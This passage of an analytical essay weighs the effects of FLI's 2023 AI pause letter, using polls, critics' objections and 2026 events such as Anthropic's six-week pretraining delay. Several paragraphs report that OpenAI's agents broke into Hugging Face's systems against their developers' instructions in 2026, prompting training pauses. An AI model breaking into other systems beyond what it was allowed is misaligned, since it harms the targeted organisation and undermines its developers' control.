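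YouGov's second poll included a small experiment that comes closer than any of these comparisons to isolating the letter's effect. YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% among people who read a plain question, 61% among those who first read about the letter and its signatories, and 60% among those who read about both the letter and its critics. With roughly 330 people in each group, a four-point gap could easily be chance. Many respondents had probably heard of the letter already, which would shrink any effect, and the experiment measured support for a pause rather than willingness to talk about fear. Even so, there is no sign that reminding people of the letter's thousand respected signatories made much difference to their answers.

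Axios concluded in September 2023 that the letter had "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears". This outside verdict supports Tegmark, but the article cites the same polls and government actions, which could all have had other causes. A daily count of news stories about extinction would help more than another poll, because it could show whether coverage jumped after GPT-4, the letter or Hinton's warnings.

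### Where opinion stands now

Americans have since become more uneasy. In 2023, 49% of respondents to the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey thought AI development was too fast, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The figure was 63% in February 2026, in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Around the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans held this view (YouGov, 2026).

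*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 17% of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42% expected a negative one. Sixty-five percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

Worry about AI is now an ordinary opinion in the United States, as Tegmark hoped. But these recent polls can't show what the letter contributed, because Americans have since had about three years of increasingly powerful AI to form their own views.

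## How did critics read the letter, and does Tegmark's account answer them?

Tegmark's September account answers the critics who called a pause unworkable well, because he agreed with them about the companies. But it is a poor response to those who accused FLI of spreading hype, because he counted what they were complaining about as a success.

### Was a pause workable?

Sundar Pichai made his "conversation starter" remark on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, where he treated the pause as a collective action problem. Each company might prefer everyone to slow down, but would still gain by carrying on itself. Pichai saw no effective way to pause without involving governments. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, and Geoffrey Hinton also thought a pause was unrealistic.

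Tegmark conceded nearly all of this in September, and in March FLI had already named a government moratorium as its fallback. The main difference was that Pichai cited the problem to explain why Google could not simply stop, while Tegmark thought Congress should therefore make Google stop.

In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that containment may suit nuclear weapons or human cloning but not language models, which are far cheaper to build and rest on widely shared know-how. A model in the same class as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 MacBook Air. A moratorium would not obviously solve this problem. The Future of Life Institute replied to such worries that the pause concerned only the largest training runs, and that six months was too short for anyone else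 to catch up.

Tegmark told Albergotti that such runs need chip clusters that governments could detect from space. But when Albergotti asked about the trend towards smaller models, Tegmark compared them to nuclear weapons that fit in a suitcase and said they made everything "even more scary". He wanted strict control of open-source models, which is hard to enforce once people have downloaded them.

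It was also unclear what would count as pausing. OpenAI said in March 2023 that it was not training GPT-5, so the leading lab may have met the letter's main demand for a while without changing its plans.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The best test of Tegmark's claim that no company can pause alone came more than three years later. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the initial stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and Amodei said he would extend it if progress on safety was unsatisfactory.

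Anthropic's slowdown in November followed other pauses by individual companies that year. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic stopped some for several weeks after incidents of its own. Those pauses were responses to things that had gone wrong, while the November slowdown was a precaution, which is closer to what FLI had asked for.

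Tegmark had said that a chief executive who tried to pause would fall behind and be replaced by somebody less cautious. Taken literally, that was wrong. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they did not obviously want a less cautious chief executive.

The delay was also small. Six weeks is less than a quarter of the pause FLI wanted, and Anthropic's research continued in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median estimate that the delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks his model's estimate is slightly too low. He expected more from another of Amodei's promises, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier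 model for capabilities research. He estimated that if Anthropic kept doing this, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than a year. By his figures, a company that stopped alone for six months would probably lose its whole lead over its American rivals. So the weaker version of Tegmark's claim still holds, that a company can pause briefly at one stage of the work and stay competitive, but nobody has shown that it could do so with the pause in the letter.

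Outsiders also cannot easily check what Anthropic is doing. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle on a fake pause. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.

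Tegmark's account of the executives looks better supported now than in 2023, when he offered little more than his sense of them from private conversations. In July 2026 employees of the leading labs wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that every company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. The statement now has 1,386 signatures, including Amodei's. Sam Altman told reporters that month that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

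These public statements roughly match the view that Tegmark had said executives held in private. However, they came after the break-in at Hugging Face, which Altman said had affected him "viscerally", so they are weak evidence of what anyone believed three years earlier.

Tegmark's description of leaders who want a pause but are held back by competition does not fit Amodei very well either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first. He also believes that good practices spread without a law. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says that those companies then take more interest in the practices. If he is right, a company that slows down alone may lead others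 to do the same, and competition constrains companies less than Tegmark suggested.

### Hype and distraction

Some of the angriest critics were people whose research FLI had cited. The letter opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, and the first work in the supporting footnote is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote that 2021 paper about the biases and environmental costs of large language models.

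The four responded on 31 March 2023 in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which attributed the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and called for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. They agreed with some of FLI's proposals but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They wanted people to discuss the dangers of worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

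Tegmark defended the citation in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. He said that citing somebody only meant claiming that they endorsed that sentence, not the whole letter. The defence fails even by that standard, because the sentence contains the phrase "human-competitive intelligence", one of the things the four objected to. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher in the footnote, had a similar complaint. Her paper argued that existing AI could worsen dangers such as climate change and nuclear war, and she told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so. Dan Hendrycks, whom FLI also cited, stood by the letter.

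Kapoor and Narayanan gave the most detailed version of the argument. They agreed with FLI that misinformation, jobs and safety were among the main risks of AI, but thought FLI had focused on a speculative version of each. On misinformation, for example, FLI worried about machines flooding the world with propaganda, while Kapoor and Narayanan worried about people trusting software that makes things up. The technology site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 personal finance articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

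Critics called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates what its target can do and so helps the company selling it. They also pointed out that a pause on new models would not address harms from models already in use. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, argued that attention to hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now".

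The philosopher Émile Torres blamed the movement behind the letter for the AI race. Torres told Popular Science, in *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, had promoted artificial general intelligence as humanity's saviour. In Torres's account, billionaires believed them and companies started building it, and then the same people became alarmed at how fast it was moving.

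FLI replied that the two kinds of concern were "not mutually exclusive". It said it was also worried about bias, misinformation, lost jobs and environmental damage, and had supported the EU's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. It answered the charge of hype by admitting it might be wrong about how soon general AI would arrive, but said the implications would be profound if it was right.

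The Stochastic Parrots authors had accused FLI of steering public discussion towards "imagined" digital minds, which is close to Tegmark's stated goal of legitimising people's anxiety. The two sides agree about what the letter did but disagree about whether it was good. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who criticises what she calls AI panic, objects to spreading fear at all, so a report that the fear has spread can hardly reassure her.

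The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who opposed the pause, also supports Tegmark on the letter's effect. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng called the pause an ill-advised proposal that had received far more attention than it deserved, and he took this as a sign that "doomsayers" were much better than optimists at framing the story of AI. He had no reason to flatter FLI, and he wrote while the proposal was still recent.

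In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries. They ran three online survey experiments, with designs registered in advance, on 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, headlines about its immediate effects on society, or headlines about its benefits, and then rated how much various risks concerned them.

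The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In every group, people worried more about those immediate harms than about extinction. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

That is strong evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed stock of worry. But most of the critics were making a claim about institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that science-fiction worries had "diverted resources", and Myers West was talking about regulators. A Senate committee has limited time for hearings, so it can't take up two issues at once as easily as a reader can worry about both. To test the critics' claim, researchers would have to look at hearings, research grants and news coverage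 rather than survey people who read headlines.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make almost the opposite complaint in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that talk of extinction has had too little effect on the public and has not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot relate the story to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they concluded that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the fear Tegmark made respectable does not move many people to act, which would fit the polls showing that few Americans rank AI as a top political issue.

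Part of the charge that the letter was hype is now harder to defend. Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Reuters that FLI was treating "a lot of questionable ideas as a given". In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so machines acting against their developers' instructions are no longer a purely hypothetical risk. Kapoor and Narayanan anticipated the danger better than some other critics, because they had warned that software assistants connected to the real world would create serious security problems. The errors, bias and badly paid work are no less real after the events of 2026.

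### Did FLI ask for too little?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, declined to sign because he thought the letter understated the problem. In an article for Time on 29 March 2023, he wrote that a six-month pause would be better than none. But he expected that if anyone built superhuman AI under present conditions, it would kill everyone on Earth, and he thought learning to build it safely could take decades. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and was willing for countries to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike.

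FLI had no real answer to the objection that six months was too short, since it admitted that the measures it wanted would take longer. Tegmark's September account helps answer it, because if the letter's main purpose was to get people talking, the pause did not have to be long enough to solve anything.

This raises the question of whether a milder demand was the best way to move the Overton window. Yudkowsky asked for something much further outside it. When a reporter quoted his prediction at a White House briefing the next day, people laughed, which suggests that the fear of ridicule Tegmark described was well founded. A call for airstrikes also would not have attracted 30,000 signatures, which were what mattered on Tegmark's theory.

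Yudkowsky also provides some of the best early support for Tegmark. In the same article, he wrote that many researchers building these systems thought they were heading for catastrophe, that more of them dared to say so in private than in public, and that they kept going because they could not stop the others. Those are Tegmark's two main claims, about silence and about the race. Yudkowsky made them within days of the letter's release, before there was a failed pause to explain away. He is not a neutral observer, but he had no stake in making FLI look good.

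FLI has since moved closer to his position by calling in 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence. Lifland also thinks making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", and wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by an international deal.

### Posturing and candour

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called the letter "virtue signaling" and said it had cost its authors credibility with the developers they needed to influence. Hoffman had financial and personal ties to the industry, having just left OpenAI's board and co-founded another AI company. The software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis made a harsher accusation in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*. He argued that because GPT-4 was the most powerful model, a ban on anything stronger would stop OpenAI from advancing while its competitors caught up, and that many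 signatories worked for those competitors.

Tegmark told Reuters that this idea was "quite hilarious" and that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. There was some reason to suspect Musk himself. His foundation was a major donor to FLI, and he had registered his AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter. But we can infer little from his motives about those of the FLI staff who wrote the letter or the professors who signed it.

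Hoffman's prediction about credibility has not held up well. Two months after the letter, the heads of the leading labs signed the CAIS statement, and in 2026 more than a thousand lab employees asked for the means to slow down. FLI organised neither, so its standing with developers may still have suffered, but they took up a similar cause anyway.

Tegmark said he wanted a pause but didn't expect one, so "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" need not be an admission of posturing, though it sounds like one. Amodei says he neither wants nor expects a pause. Posturing would mean demanding a pause in public while hoping not to get it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa suspected Anthropic of something like this in June 2026, when it proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down", he told Scientific American's *Anthropic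 warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. There is no comparable evidence against Tegmark, who has kept asking for a halt in one form or another since the letter.

Demanding something you do not expect to get is not generally dishonest. Human rights groups call for the release of prisoners whom they expect a government to keep, and nobody feels cheated when the prisoners are not released. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabe go further and accuse much of the AI safety world of hiding its real views for tactical reasons. They argue that many people privately think a saner world would stop the race to general AI, but publicly ask for something milder because it seems more realistic. Anyone who believes in stopping can simply say so. By this standard, Tegmark was honest in asking for a pause, and the people who wanted one but kept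 quiet because it seemed hopeless were misleading the public.

The case against Tegmark is that people may assume that whoever demands a pause expects to get one. Somebody who signed in April, or a legislator who spent an afternoon on the proposal, might feel used on learning that Tegmark had never expected a pause and cared most about the conversation. Few of the early signatories can have been misled, since almost none of those whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had much hope of a pause, but nobody knows what the tens of thousands who signed later expected.

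FLI also falls short of Leahy and Gabe's standard in one respect. It could have written in its FAQ that the labs would probably refuse and that it was asking anyway. Bengio said nearly that at the time, and it didn't weaken his argument.

FLI had a respectable reason to sound hopeful in March and avoid predicting that no lab would pause. If each lab would pause only if it expected the others to, such a prediction would make a pause less likely. But FLI had an equally good reason to sound unsurprised in September.
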